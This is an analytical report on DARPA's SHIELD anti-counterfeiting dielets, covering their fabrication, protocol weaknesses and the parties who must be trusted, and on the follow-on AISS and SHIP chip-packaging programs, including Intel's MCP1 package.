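By 2015 DARPA's researchers were using dummy dielets to practice cutting, sorting and placing. A silicon die measuring 100 by 100 by 20 micrometers weighs about half a microgram. Ordinary assembly machines pick up a die with a nozzle and release it over the right spot, but a die this light may not fall. The forces holding it to the tool can equal or exceed its weight, according to *Encapsulation Process for Semiconductor Devices* (Chorosinski, Ralston and Sundaram, 2020), a Northrop patent that came out of the SHIELD contract.

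Northrop's solution was to make each dielet bigger after cutting it. Technicians first program and test the dielets on the wafer and map the good ones. They cut grooves partway through the wafer from the front, stick the front to a stretchable tape, and grind down the back until the grooves separate the dielets. Ultraviolet light then softens the tape between the dielets but not beneath them, where the dielets block it. Finally, the technicians stretch the tape to as much as five times its original length, which widens the gaps while the dielets stay stuck.

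The technicians then press the spread-out dielets into a layer of resin or similar material, peel off the tape and add another layer on top. They do this in a vacuum to avoid air pockets. They harden the sheet in an oven for an hour at about 160 degrees Celsius, which is below the temperature the heat sensor has to detect, so the process should not register as soldering. Finally, they cut the sheet into blocks of 200 by 200 by 40 micrometers, each containing a dielet. A block has eight times the volume of a bare dielet, and standard machines can pick it up, test it and place it.

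In the patent's worked example, a piece of silicon 1.2 by 1.6 millimeters yields 192 dielets. The inventors say the process can scale up to a whole wafer, but handling 4 million dielets at a time would be much harder. Garrou gives the width of the cutting lines as 20 micrometers, so each dielet takes up a square 120 micrometers on a side, and cutting wastes about 30 percent of the silicon. Garrou calls placing such small dies "challenging" but reports that Northrop had found a way to insert them into host packages.

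The resin may also work against the fragility that DARPA wanted, because a coating that protects a dielet from an assembly machine might also protect it from a counterfeiter's tools. Draper's grooves and Northrop's resin came from separate projects, and a finished product would have needed both to work together.

### Ways into the package

Who would put the dielet into the package, and at what stage, mattered more than finding space for it. A dielet covers 0.01 square millimeters, about 1/80,000 of the area of an 800-square-millimeter accelerator die, so it fits almost anywhere in a package.

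SRI added its dielet during packaging. Kyocera, a Japanese maker of ceramic packages and a partner in the project, supplied a package with 228 leads and a small well for the dielet. The host chip was a processor-like Xilinx part whose circuits the buyer can configure after purchase. Kane and colleagues do not list Xilinx as a partner. The main cooperation seems to have come from Kyocera, although someone still had to supply a Xilinx die. For a security die that needs no connection to its host, an agreement with the packager may be enough.

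Northrop's patent covers a similar stage in a more common kind of package. Before the factory seals the package, a machine places the resin-coated dielet on the lead frame, the metal structure that supports a chip and forms its pins. This adds a step to the assembly line but requires no new equipment.

For parts that already exist, Bernstein and colleagues suggest gluing the dielet to the outside of the package with epoxy. This is the easiest method because it requires no change to the package, and it would let the Pentagon protect chips already in its warehouses. It also depends most heavily on the dielet's fragility, since a counterfeiter can reach the dielet without opening the package. Whoever attaches the dielet must first be sure that the part is genuine. DARPA's announcement refers to attaching dielets to "existing trusted components", which assumes that someone has already established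 that they are genuine.

SRI's business plan went further and moved dielet installation out of the chip company. The manufacturer would ship finished parts to a separate SHIELD facility, which would install the dielets and either return the parts or forward them to a distributor or equipment maker. A chipmaker could join without changing its production line, which should make it easier to persuade. But each part would be shipped an extra time and handled by another company, adding the kind of risk SHIELD was meant to address. The shipping and handling would probably also cost more than the one-cent dielet.

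The same slides propose several uses outside the package. Manufacturers could attach a dielet to a photomask and check it each time the mask changed hands. To track a wafer through the factory, they could put a dielet on the blank wafer or in the strips between chips that the saw later removes. They could also copy the dielet's circuit into an unused corner of the host chip. This would remove the handling problem, but the circuit would no longer have the independence of a separate die. These were ideas for later work, and the demonstration SRI described used the Kyocera package.

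### No wire to the host chip

DARPA specified that the dielet would have no electrical connection to the host, the part it protected. The host's designer therefore did not have to change anything or reveal how the host worked, and a faulty dielet could not easily damage it. The same dielet could also go on a memory chip, a processor or a single transistor. The trusted interposer that Williams and colleagues propose would require much more cooperation from the host's designer.

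Because of this independence, the dielet could not observe the host chip. Its sensors recorded what happened to the package, such as heat, and its key proved its own identity. Neither depended on whether the host was running or what it was running. The dielet also could not confirm electrically that the right chip was still in the package. Someone who opened the package and replaced the host without disturbing the dielet or setting off a sensor would have a counterfeit that passed every check. DARPA therefore wanted the sensors to catch attempts to open the package, and their coverage mattered as much as the strength of the encryption.

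A later patent, *System and method for providing security services* (2023), describes a reader on an expansion card inside a computer, with its antenna fixed over a Northrop dielet on the processor. A server could then challenge the dielet every time the computer started, or continuously, without anyone visiting the machine. The card would also record fingerprints of the computer's software and components and use the dielet's key to protect data, but the dielet would still supply only its key and its answers, over a radio link. If the computer had no dielet, the patent would allow one on the card instead, but that dielet would not be attached to the processor.

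A reader mounted this way would solve the range problem, and a server could confirm every few minutes that a particular dielet was still in a particular machine. That could help an inspector check where registered AI accelerators were, but not how their owner was using them, because the dielet would send the same response whether the accelerator was switched off or training a model that a treaty had banned.

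## SHIELD: who had to be trusted and what became of it

A buyer using SHIELD would not have to trust the distributors who had handled a part, but would still have to trust the people who designed the dielet, made it, gave it a key, put it into a package and ran the server. SHIELD aimed to make counterfeiting unprofitable, which would deter criminals. But Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* reports that Serge Leef, who ran the program in its last years, said DARPA also had counterfeiting for intelligence purposes in mind. A spy agency can afford to lose money on every fake chip, and it may find it easier to recruit someone inside the scheme than to copy a dielet.

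### From the design office to the reader

The table follows one of SRI's dielets. It lists who could defeat the check at each step and how far the damage would spread.

| Step | Who controls it | What a dishonest insider could do | Parts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | SRI and its partners | Hide a way to extract keys | Every dielet of that design |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Alter the circuit to the same end | Every dielet from the altered masks |
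| Key loading | The wafer-test station | Keep a copy of the keys | Every dielet the station programs |
| Transport | Carriers | Steal dielets before anyone has put them in packages | One shipment |
| Insertion | Chipmaker, packager or separate SHIELD facility | Put genuine dielets into bad parts | Every part the facility handles |
| Verification | Server operator | Approve a fake, or answer in a dielet's place | Every enrolled dielet |
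| Reading | Owner of the probe and phone | Show the operator a false pass | The parts checked with that phone |

A bad design or a dishonest foundry would do the most damage. Taking samples apart could expose a foundry's changes. If dielets really cost a cent each, a laboratory could afford to destroy thousands, and the main expense would be its time. Taking samples apart would not help if the designer had hidden the weakness in the intended circuit.

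Stolen keys are harder to notice, because someone who controlled the wafer-test station could copy every key it loaded and the dielets would still work normally. Northrop's dielets may not have needed keys loaded this way, but according to Leef in AFCEA, the server still received identity data from each dielet at enrollment, so someone would have had to protect that exchange.

The tamper sensors add another party that must be trusted. Freifeld and Chaparala want a "trusted site" to put the initial charge on Draper's sensor, calibrate it, and then remove all access to reprogramming. If the site left that access open, someone could later recharge the sensor and erase the evidence of heat or X-rays.

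The insertion facility holds genuine dielets and decides which chips they go with. SRI's business plan could have put this step and several others under one company. Bernstein and colleagues list services that a seller of such tags could offer, including remotely controlling the readers and the machines that place the dielets, and managing the product data. This would be convenient for a chipmaker, but one dishonest company, or one break-in at an honest company, could then corrupt both the pairing of dielets with chips and the record of those pairings.

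A compromised reader is a smaller danger because it doesn't hold the dielet's key. It can show its user a false result, but it can't produce an answer that the server would accept, so a comparison with the server's log would expose the deception. The reported location could still be false. Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* describes the probe as reading the dielet's GPS position, but a dielet without a battery, a fraction of a millimeter wide, could hardly contain a satellite receiver. The position would have to come from the phone, and anyone who controlled the phone could falsify it.

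### Who keeps the keys

Because the server holds a copy of every dielet's key, its operator could produce answers identical to a dielet's own without the dielet being present. If a chipmaker accused the operator of approving fakes, no outsider could tell from the log of past checks whether the dielets or the operator had produced the correct answers. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem because the checker holds a key that can verify answers but cannot create them.

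SRI ran its server on Amazon's cloud and kept the dielets' keys in Amazon's key management service. Such a service lets software use a key without copying it out, which makes it harder to steal the whole database. It offers less protection against an operator who has permission to use the keys, and none if someone had already copied them at the wafer-test station. Buyers also had to trust Amazon, which an American defense contractor might not mind but a foreign government probably would.

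DARPA (2014) had imagined a central server owned by the industry. Chipmakers might have preferred that to one owned by the Pentagon, but they would still have depended on a single operator to keep the keys for a weapon's parts secret and available for as long as the weapon was in service.

Later researchers have tried to avoid having one party hold all the secrets. *AuthenTree* (2025) proposes that several chiplets in a package together authenticate the others. They use multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. On five test designs, the added circuits took up as little as 0.48 percent of the area, and a check took less than a microsecond. However, the chiplets have to exchange messages, and a SHIELD dielet has no wire to anything else in its package.

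### Weaknesses in the protocol

In 2014, when SHIELD had barely started, academic researchers called for open evaluation and a thorough security analysis. Chenglu Jin and Marten van Dijk of the University of Connecticut supplied an analysis the next year. The journal version, *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD* (2019), shows that the example protocol in DARPA's call for proposals could leak whether the tamper sensors had tripped, so a defender could not rely on the sensors to expose an attack.

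Their repair adds a counter that never repeats. The dielet encrypts the server's challenge together with the current counter value, then combines the result with its sensor reading. In symbols, the answer is

R = Enc(C ‖ counter) ⊕ S

where C is the challenge, S is the sensor reading, ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end, and ⊕ is a bit-by-bit combination that anyone who knows Enc(C ‖ counter) can undo. The server has the key, so it can recover S. To everyone else the answer looks different each time, even if the sensor reading has stayed the same.

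The repaired protocol is also more efficient. According to Jin and van Dijk's slides, it sends 258 bits instead of the 448 in DARPA's example, needs one encryption instead of two, and halves the number of exchanges with the server. The shorter messages would save only about 50 milliseconds at the 4,000 bits per second of Berkeley's experimental radio. Fewer trips across the internet would probably save more time, and dropping an encryption matters because the dielet has so little power. The new circuits for this protocol and for setting up the dielets would occupy 4 percent of the area DARPA allowed.

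If the counter has jumped since the last official check, the server can also infer that someone has been querying the dielet in private. *RSA Background and Timing Attack* (van Dijk, Haider and colleagues, 2017), a university lecture that covers the SHIELD analysis, adds that the counter stops at a maximum value. This limits side-channel attacks, in which someone measures a chip's power use during many encryptions and works out the key from small variations.

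A maximum also means that a dielet can answer only a limited number of checks in its life. That hardly matters for a part that a few distributors and manufacturers scan, but it would matter if the reader were built into a computer, as a 2023 patent proposes, and could challenge the dielet continuously. A check every five minutes comes to about 105,000 a year, so the designers would have to choose between a high limit, which weakens protection against side channels, and a low one, which would make the dielet stop answering while its host still works.

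Jin and van Dijk wrote that their findings were of the utmost importance to DARPA's contractors. It is unclear whether the contractors used them. SRI's slides and poster outline the check but don't specify how the dielet encrypts its sensor readings, so the finished hardware may or may not have had the flaw.

The two researchers also worked out how to set up a dielet safely, which they say nobody had done in detail. In their scheme, each dielet contains a random number generator and creates its own key and identity number, and all the dielets on a wafer can do this at once. Setup can happen only once, and activation takes two phases. As a result, the buyer does not have to trust whoever carries the dielets from the factory to the insertion facility.

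But Jin and van Dijk's scheme assumes that the buyer can trust the factory and the insertion facility. Their view that transit is the main threat follows from that assumption. SRI's prototypes did not obviously satisfy it, because they were made at an unaccredited plant. The scheme would therefore remove the need to trust the carrier, but not most of the other parties in the table above.

Ozcanhan and Turksonmez (2020), in *A Strong Mutual Authentication Protocol for SHIELD*, judge that SHIELD "has not matured yet" and that the improved protocols are still vulnerable to known side-channel attacks. This only partly contradicts Jin and van Dijk, who said that their counter made such attacks more difficult, not impossible. Ozcanhan and Turksonmez propose mutual authentication, in which each side must prove its identity to the other. They concede that their protocol sends more data, uses more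 memory and requires more encryption than the earlier ones, and so consumes more energy.

That is an obstacle for a die with so little power and memory to spare. Still, the danger is narrower than the one the database poses, because each dielet has its own key. An attacker who extracted one key could imitate only that dielet, so to imitate a million parts, the attacker would have to extract a million keys or break into the server.

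### The binding problem

Even a perfect protocol authenticates only the dielet. Kane and colleagues write that the dielet guarantees the host chip's authenticity, but that guarantee also depends on the honesty and care of the facility that inserts the dielet, and on the dielet's fragility and sensors.

Other tracking systems have the same difficulty. *Potential applications of Distributed Ledger Technology to the Defence Support Network* (2018), a study of shared tamper-resistant databases in military logistics, calls it the "digital-physical gap". A circuit board's serial number can be secure in the database while the board itself is a fake. The study left supply-chain tracking off its short list of four uses for this reason, although it described the idea as worth more work. It added that an enemy able to make a malicious board could probably forge a serial number too.

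SHIELD narrows this gap considerably, because a secret key inside a fragile die is much harder to copy than a printed number. The gap between the dielet and the chip beside it remains. Bernstein and colleagues proposed using IBM software to connect SHIELD to a blockchain, the kind of ledger the study examined. The blockchain would record each handover, inspection and installation, and no single company could quietly rewrite the record. But if the insertion facility had paired a dielet with the wrong chip, the ledger would preserve that mistake too.

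The same slides suggest one way to check the host itself. Many chips have built-in circuits that run a fixed test and produce a known output, which the ledger could store for later comparison. This would help detect a crude substitute, but all good chips of one design should give the same output, so a match would be little evidence of which individual chip was in the package. A fake that copied the design closely might also pass.

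SHIELD's security therefore depends mostly on the physical attachment, and there is little public evidence that the attachment is secure. Draper made and tested many versions of its fragile die to see whether they broke as its computer models predicted. This is a weaker test than giving skilled attackers finished packages and asking them to move a dielet from one to another. According to RFID Journal, Northrop planned a more realistic trial for the last phase of its contract, in which it would mix counterfeit parts into real supply chains and count how many the system caught. Even that would mainly have tested SHIELD against ordinary fakes, unless the testers had also tried to transplant dielets.

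### The search for customers

DARPA had reason to expect demand. The military estimated that up to 15 percent of its spare and replacement parts were counterfeit, Scientific American reports, and the agency planned to spend $50 million on SHIELD over four years. Northrop planned a fully working dielet by January 2018, demonstrations at equipment makers by January 2019, and possibly full-scale production later that year.

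The program seems to have fallen behind. In January 2019, when Northrop was due to finish, Route Fifty reported that DARPA was testing two prototype dielets and that one cent was still a target price. Around the same year, Leef told AFCEA that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6 on the nine-level scale the Pentagon uses, which means a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. Level 9 is for technology proven in actual operations.

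DARPA develops technology but relies on others to use it, so Leef was looking for what the agency calls transition partners. He mentioned a large defense contractor that wanted to track parts, and a weapons platform still being planned, whose managers hoped to track their supply chain from the start. He was also working with chip companies that might license the technology for their security products, and he suggested medicines, rare wines and luxury goods as other markets. He did not name any of these possible customers.

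DARPA now lists the program as complete and does not mention any use in the field. There appears to be no public record of a weapon or commercial product that contains SHIELD dielets, or of results from Northrop's planned test with counterfeits. A contractor could be using the technology quietly, or a chip company could hold an unannounced license. The 2023 patent, which relies on a Northrop dielet, suggests that someone still thought the idea had a future. But adoption at the scale DARPA intended, with dielets in cheap parts throughout the world's supply chains, would be hard to miss.

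DARPA has not explained the outcome on its program page, and the technology may not have been the main obstacle. The benefits of SHIELD grow with the number of parts that have a dielet, so the first chipmaker to join would pay for packaging changes and gain little. Bernstein and colleagues appealed to chipmakers' self-interest with an estimate that counterfeiting cost American chipmakers $7.5 billion a year in revenue. But that loss is spread across the industry, so a single company acting alone could not expect to recover much of it.

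A rule could have solved this by making everyone join at once. Northrop engineer Scott Suko thought the Pentagon's existing traceability rules might make defense contractors the first customers, but a contractor could meet those rules without buying a dielet. The Pentagon also had simpler options that required no space inside the package and no change to how packagers work. It was already testing and using inks containing plant DNA to mark parts, and a startup called DUST Identity was developing diamond-dust tags that a company could spray onto a finished component.

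### AISS: security on the main die

DARPA's next program in this area, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), put the security circuits on the host's own die. Leef also ran this program and planned for it to last four years. He told AFCEA that he wanted to make security in chips "as common as fluoride in water". Design software would add the protections automatically, so a company without security specialists could still produce a reasonably secure chip.

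Breaking Defense reported in May 2020 that AISS had two parts. One was a "security engine", an upgradable block of circuitry that would defend a chip and help its owners manage it over its lifetime. The other, led by the design-software company Synopsys, would fit that engine into systems-on-chip, which combine a processor and many other functions on one die. The program covered four types of attack: side-channel attacks, malicious circuitry, reverse engineering, and the supply-chain frauds that SHIELD had addressed.

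Nobody can peel such a block off and move it to a fake, so SHIELD's binding problem largely disappears. Unlike a SHIELD dielet, the block can also be wired to the circuits around it.

AISS gives up the independence of a separate die, so the buyer has to trust the host chip's designer, the supplier of the security engine, the design software that installs it and the foundry that makes the whole chip. This is reasonable when the chipmaker is a willing partner and the threat comes later in the supply chain. AISS is much less useful to a buyer who suspects the chipmaker, or to a government that wants to check chips made by a rival.

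AISS also leaves the level of protection to the host chip's designer. Leef expected the most secure chips to be larger and more expensive, and some to run slower or use more power, so the software would let each company choose how much security to include. A buyer who wanted more protection could not add it afterward, whereas anyone with a SHIELD dielet and epoxy could have attached the dielet to a finished part.

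## SHIP: dies from several companies in one commercial package

A SHIELD dielet shared a package with its host chip but was not wired to it. The Pentagon's next packaging program, State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP), began in 2019 and joined dies from different companies so closely that they worked as one device. ("Heterogeneous" means the dies can come from different makers and manufacturing processes.) SHIP's main aim was access to advanced packaging, but it is useful here because Intel used the Pentagon's money to build other companies' dies into its own product, and much of how it did so is public.

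### Small orders from a large production line

A commercial packaging line makes money on long runs of identical parts. The US Department of Defense wants short runs of many different parts, which it calls "low-volume, high-mix" requirements, and a chipmaker has little reason to interrupt a long run for one of them. SHIP tried to solve this problem by reusing dies. If most of a military part consists of dies that already sell commercially, only one die, or only the package, has to be new. *State of the Art (SOTA) Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) Program* (Crum, 2022) describes a catalog from which a buyer could order a standard, modified or custom part. Crum, who led the program, wanted a self-supporting business and saw the prototypes as a way to test that business model.

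The Navy's engineering center in Crane, Indiana, managed the work. Its first request to industry was more cautious than the program that followed. According to 3D InCites, a site that covers chip packaging, Crane wanted a commercially owned American facility that could handle export-controlled and possibly secret designs and would eventually hold DMEA accreditation. Commercial customers would bring in enough work for the facility to pay for itself. The technical lead was Brett Hamilton, the Navy engineer who had told Congress in 2015 that testing could not solve the Pentagon's chip problem. He wanted packages that put military-only dies beside the newest commercial ones.

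For the planning phase, NSWC Crane (2019) chose Intel and Xilinx for digital packages, and Keysight, GE Research, Qorvo and Northrop Grumman for radio packages. It used a flexible type of contract and made the awards in less than 90 days. An official there thought the usual process could have taken two years. I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted* puts the cost of this phase at roughly $25 million.

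In October 2020 the Department of Defense gave Intel and Qorvo $172.7 million for SHIP's second phase, more than three times what DARPA had planned to spend on SHIELD. The department presented the award as a break with an older security model that had "severely limited our ability to work with leading-edge firms." Crum's slides from 2022 describe an approach that relies on standard commercial production and quantifiable assurance, and they do not mention accreditation.

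Qorvo's branch was a packaging service for radio modules. 3D InCites reports that the company planned a design center and an assembly and test center in Richardson, Texas, with methods it already used at high volume overseas. Military contractors would design their own modules with Qorvo's design kits, and Qorvo would assemble them at commercially competitive prices. Crum called the first prototypes "pipe cleaners" because they were meant to expose problems in design and assembly. A service that accepts customers' designs might suit a security die better than a catalog of Intel products, but Qorvo's service handled radio parts, not large processors.

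### What is inside MCP1

Intel called its first SHIP product MCP1. The package is for radar and electronic warfare, and it turns a radio signal directly into digital data without the usual chain of analog parts. Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues, in *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package*, describe three kinds of die in it:

- A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase, processes the data. Intel made it on its own 10 nm process.
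- A data-converter die has four converters that turn radio signals into numbers and four that do the reverse, at up to 64 billion samples a second. Since a converter needs at least two samples for each cycle of a wave, it can capture a band 32 GHz wide.
- A transceiver die exchanges data with the rest of the system over up to 16 high-speed channels.

The converter came from outside Intel. Poonjolai and colleagues do not name the supplier, but the Intel talk *Chiplet Technologies for an Emerging Ecosystem* (Kehlet, 2020) lists a four-channel converter from Jariet Technologies that already worked with Intel's interface. GlobalFoundries had made it on a 14 nm process. If this converter was the die in MCP1, or a predecessor of it, then the outside die in the Pentagon's showcase package came from a production line that had no accreditation at the time.

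Esposito (2023), in *Intel Agilex 9 Direct RF-Series FPGAs with Integrated 64 Gsps Data Converters*, shows how much Intel reused. The converter in MCP1 had already appeared in an earlier Intel package with an older FPGA. Intel then changed one or two dies at a time to make the rest of the series:

| Package | Product name | Converters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP1 | AGRW014 | 4 in, 4 out | Newer FPGA and transceiver beside the existing converter die |
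| MCP2 | AGRW027 | 8 in, 8 out | Larger FPGA, second converter die |
| MCP3 (apparently) | AGRM027 | 20 in, 16 out, at lower speeds | New kind of converter die |
| MCP4 | AGRW039 | Two converter dies | Still larger FPGA, newer memory connections |

This is good evidence for SHIP's business model. Once a die fits the interface, Intel can reuse it in other products without its maker having to redesign it. According to Poonjolai and colleagues, a customer could even replace the FPGA with a custom chip and keep the dies around it.

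### Silicon bridges and a shared interface

Many AI accelerators have an interposer under all their dies. Intel puts a small sliver of silicon only where two dies meet, a method it calls the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge, or EMIB. Poonjolai and colleagues describe how the company makes one:

1. A chip factory prints several layers of fine wiring on a silicon wafer. Technicians grind the wafer to less than 75 micrometers thick and cut it into bridges.
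2. A separate line builds up the package's base from layers of resin and metal, then makes cavities in it for the bridges.
3. Machines glue the bridges into the cavities, cover them with the last layers and make vertical connections down to them.
4. The assembly line presses the dies onto the base under heat, so that the edges of neighboring dies rest on the same bridge, and fills the gap underneath with epoxy.

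The wires on a bridge are 2 micrometers wide and 2 micrometers apart, so each layer fits 250 wires per millimeter of die edge, compared with the 28 to 34 Kehlet gives for ordinary packaging. The rest of the base stays ordinary and cheap. But this kind of bridge contains only wiring, so it cannot hold the security circuits that Williams and colleagues want to put in an interposer.

Both dies must also use those wires in the same way, and Intel's Advanced Interface Bus (AIB) defines how. Ordinary links between chips send data over a few very fast wires, which takes extra circuitry and power at both ends. AIB uses many slower wires, up to 1,920 per interface by Esposito's count. Intel's *Heterogeneous Integration Enables Next Generation Systems* gives about 1 picojoule per bit for AIB and 16 for a typical fast link. At Esposito's top rate of 960 billion bits a second, AIB would use roughly 1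 watt and the fast link roughly 15.

AIB's original version fits 349 connection points into a square millimeter, so a full set of 1,920 takes up about 5.5 square millimeters of silicon. That is 550 times the area of a SHIELD dielet, which could hold perhaps four such points. A security die that only had to identify itself could use a much narrower connection, but one that had to monitor the data moving through an accelerator would need a wide one, and so could not be nearly as small as a dielet.

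AIB is a physical standard for how bits cross from one die to another. Designers add protocols on top of it to define what the bits mean. AIB does not establish that the other die is genuine or behaves as it should.

### From DARPA's CHIPS program to SHIP

Intel created AIB and developed it with money from a DARPA program called CHIPS (Common Heterogeneous Integration and IP Reuse Strategies). The program was meant to let engineers build systems from interchangeable dies. Dies from different companies need a common interface to be interchangeable, and according to Kehlet, the industry had failed to set a standard on its own before the government stepped in.

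In July 2018, Intel offered participants in DARPA's CHIPS program a royalty-free license to AIB (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Provides Royalty-Free License for Data Bus to DARPA’s Modular Chips Initiative*). It later handed the specification to the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group separate from DARPA's program despite the name. AnandTech's *Intel Joins CHIPS Alliance, Contributes Advanced Interface Bus* reports that the Alliance took control of further development and gave Intel a seat on its board. Crane called CHIPS a "precursor for SHIP", and SHIP's original request required bidders to follow the interface standards from DARPA's program.

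A public interface helps anyone who wants to put a die in someone else's package. The converter company could design for AIB without seeing the inside of Intel's FPGA, and Intel did not need the converter's circuit diagrams. But AIB was less neutral in practice. Kehlet's list from November 2020 has 21 designs that used AIB or would use it, and the only five in production were all Intel products. TSMC made four of those five, so Intel was already used to packaging dies from a competitor's factory.

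Esposito's slides point to another standard, UCIe, for future packages. Many large chip companies support it, so an outside die built for it might fit more hosts. Its first version did not settle the security question either. *ToSHI*, a survey of security risks in multi-chip packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, found that this version gave package designers no guidance on security policies.

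### Heat, damp and hidden circuits

Putting more dies into a package creates more joints that can fail. To check the method, Intel built a test package with a dummy processor of 25 by 33 millimeters, several smaller dies, two stacks of high-bandwidth memory and eight bridges. This package is closer to an AI accelerator than to MCP1, because the dummy processor is about as large as the biggest accelerator dies and accelerators also use high-bandwidth memory. Intel then put 240 units from three production lots through each of four stresses, and tested at least 135 units of MCP1, also from three lots.

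| Stress | Test package | MCP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Damp storage | 30°C, 60% humidity, 9 days | Applied before the other stresses |
| Hot, humid air | 110°C, 85% humidity, 275 hours with voltage | 110°C, 85% humidity, 264 hours without voltage |
| Milder humidity with power on | Not listed | 85°C, 85% humidity, 1,000 hours |
| Heating and cooling | −55 to 125°C, 1,500 cycles | −55 to 125°C, 1,000 cycles |
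| Dry heat | 150°C, 1,500 hours | 150°C, 1,000 hours |

Poonjolai and colleagues report no failures in any of these tests. At 95 percent confidence, that rules out a failure rate above about 1.2 percent under the test conditions for the 240 units, and above about 2.2 percent for MCP1's 135 units. The harsh conditions simulate years of normal use, and the engineers used the results to estimate a field failure rate of 0.1 percent. This is solid evidence that dies from different sources can survive together in one package.

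The stress tests don't show whether anyone tampered with the parts. Engineers took electrical measurements before, during and after each stress and looked for changes, but a hidden circuit present from the start would give the same readings throughout. Random sampling works well for defects that occur by chance, but if a saboteur altered ten units for one customer in a large production run, a random sample of 135 would probably miss all ten.

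Intel also did the testing itself. Eleven of the paper's 12 authors worked for Intel, and the other was Crum. That is normal for a reliability study, because the manufacturer wants to find weak joints before its customers do. But in a search for tampering, the manufacturer would be one of the suspects. Vashistha and colleagues found that research on chip packaging concentrates on reliability and has barely addressed security, so Intel's focus on reliability was not unusual.

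### The security that SHIP promised

Security was part of SHIP from the beginning. Hamilton said the Navy had "extensive technical means" to assure the integrity of SHIP's products, but did not describe them. Poonjolai and colleagues list the ability to add specialty defense chiplets among the benefits, for both performance and security. They also claim better resistance to cyberattacks, data theft and side-channel attacks. Their paper reports the results of every heat and humidity test but gives no measurements to support these claims.

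The claim that a multi-chip package can protect a design's confidentiality is plausible even without measurements. The package can use dies from several foundries, so a buyer can keep a secret function on its own die and add it during packaging. The FPGA also helps, because its owner loads the final circuit after delivery and Intel need never see it. Neither method shows that the package is free of tampering.

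The Pentagon promised "measurably secure" packaging when it announced SHIP's second phase. In a 2023 paper, Poonjolai and colleagues write that the program's assurance analysis had been "kicked off". The analysts were to identify the main threats of theft and malicious change, review Intel's existing processes in detail, and look for gaps in its protections. The work was at an early stage, although Intel had already delivered its first prototypes that April. The analysts may have finished since, but no result appears to be public.

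SHIP also had a branch called Secure Packaging. Crum describes its goal as a way to design packages for export-controlled and classified parts, with a set of security features to choose from and prototypes to demonstrate them. If the program ever built a separate security die, it most likely did so in this branch, which is also the part of the program that officials had most reason to keep quiet about.

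#### A security block in place of a security die

Early descriptions of SHIP suggested that secure military dies would sit beside commercial ones. Intel said in October 2020 that its prototypes would combine special-purpose government chips with its own products. An I-Connect007 columnist, a former contractor for Crane, described combining "highly secure" Pentagon dielets with Intel's silicon.

A month later, Kehlet described something different. Intel planned a security block of 1 square millimeter or less that designers would build into each chiplet. It would hold keys in tiny fuses and use standard encryption methods to guard against counterfeit or malicious chiplets, unauthorized firmware (built-in software) and firmware theft. Intrinsix supplied a product that was probably this block or a closely related one. Its parent, CEVA (2022), announced that the Pentagon's program had "selected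 and deployed" the product and that Lockheed Martin had adopted it.

*CEVA Fortrix SecureD2D IP* (Rajendiran, 2022) describes a design in which every chiplet in the package contains a small controller. The main chiplet, which can be an FPGA, stores the firmware for all the other chiplets in a protected area. When the package starts, the main chiplet checks each of the others over a dedicated connection and sends encrypted firmware to those that pass.

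In this design, the host die checks the other dies in the package. That suits a company such as Intel, which has to confirm that an outside supplier's die is genuine before letting it handle data. A treaty inspector would need the reverse, a small die that checks the large one. Under this design, the inspector's die would receive its firmware from the chip it was supposed to monitor. Its designers could avoid this by giving it permanent firmware of its own, but the host would then have to work with a die it could not control.

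Neither Poonjolai and colleagues nor Esposito mentions this block in MCP1. The converter die may not have had one, since it came from an earlier product. The FPGA has its own root of trust. In *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex Devices*, Altera, which designs these FPGAs, describes a unit inside the FPGA that starts from fixed memory, verifies its own firmware and then checks the circuit the owner wants to load.

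No one seems to have publicly shown a SHIP product with a separate security die. Esposito lists security as one of three kinds of chiplet that outside companies were developing. He also counts six chiplets from the defense industry without saying what they do, and one of those could be a security die. The packages in Esposito's slides contain only FPGAs, converters and transceivers, as does MCP4, which came out three years later.

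### Intel's package, Intel's terms

To get its die into MCP1, the converter company had to build Intel's interface into the die and space the connection points to match Intel's bridges. Intel designed the package, made the FPGA and bridges, assembled the parts and tested the result. For the radio connections, Intel developed its own automated tester, which works at up to 40 GHz.

Intel had good reasons to cooperate. The converter made its FPGA more valuable, the government was paying, and the FPGA controlled the converter die. A security die by itself offers the host chip's maker none of these advantages. It takes up space and may restrict what the customer can do with the product. SHIP is therefore evidence that a chipmaker will accept an outside die that improves its product, but it provides little evidence about whether a chipmaker would accept one that restricts how the product is used.

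A buyer of MCP1 has to trust Intel more than anyone else. As integrator, Intel could have substituted a die, changed the wiring in a bridge or falsified a test, and it also made the largest die. The buyer also has to place some trust in the converter company and its foundry, because Intel could not easily inspect their work. Vashistha and colleagues note that a package designer usually lacks a chiplet's layout and test patterns. Only the company that designed the chiplet can properly validate it, and they found no independent body that validates chiplets.

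*AuthenTree* compares earlier academic schemes for authenticating the chiplets in a package and finds that they all rely on a single trusted chiplet, the integrator's, for the final decision. If that chiplet is compromised, the result can't be trusted. AuthenTree instead spreads the decision over several chiplets, but that would not help much in MCP1, where Intel made most of the dies and assembled them all.

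This risk was acceptable to the Pentagon because Intel is an American company with American plants, and the department could write its own conditions into the contract. For SHIP, the department did not have to persuade anyone who distrusted both Intel and the US government.

### From BAE Systems to a Navy helicopter

Intel and Qorvo delivered their first prototypes to the defense contractor BAE Systems on April 6, 2023. Intel said it had delivered MCP1 six quarters early. According to NSTXL (2023), which administered the contracts, BAE would be the first defense company to put the devices into a "program of record" (an approved military program with its own funding).

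The Pentagon had already started a follow-on project, Stimulating Transition for Advanced Microelectronics Packaging (STAMP). NSTXL's *DoW Rapidly Transitioning Microelectronic Technology into Field through STAMP* (2022) describes it as a pilot that gave chosen contractors early access to MCP1 and MCP2 so they could start fitting the packages into existing systems. SHIP's managers thus paid contractors to become customers. SHIELD had no comparable project, and its managers were still looking for customers when the technology was nearly finished.

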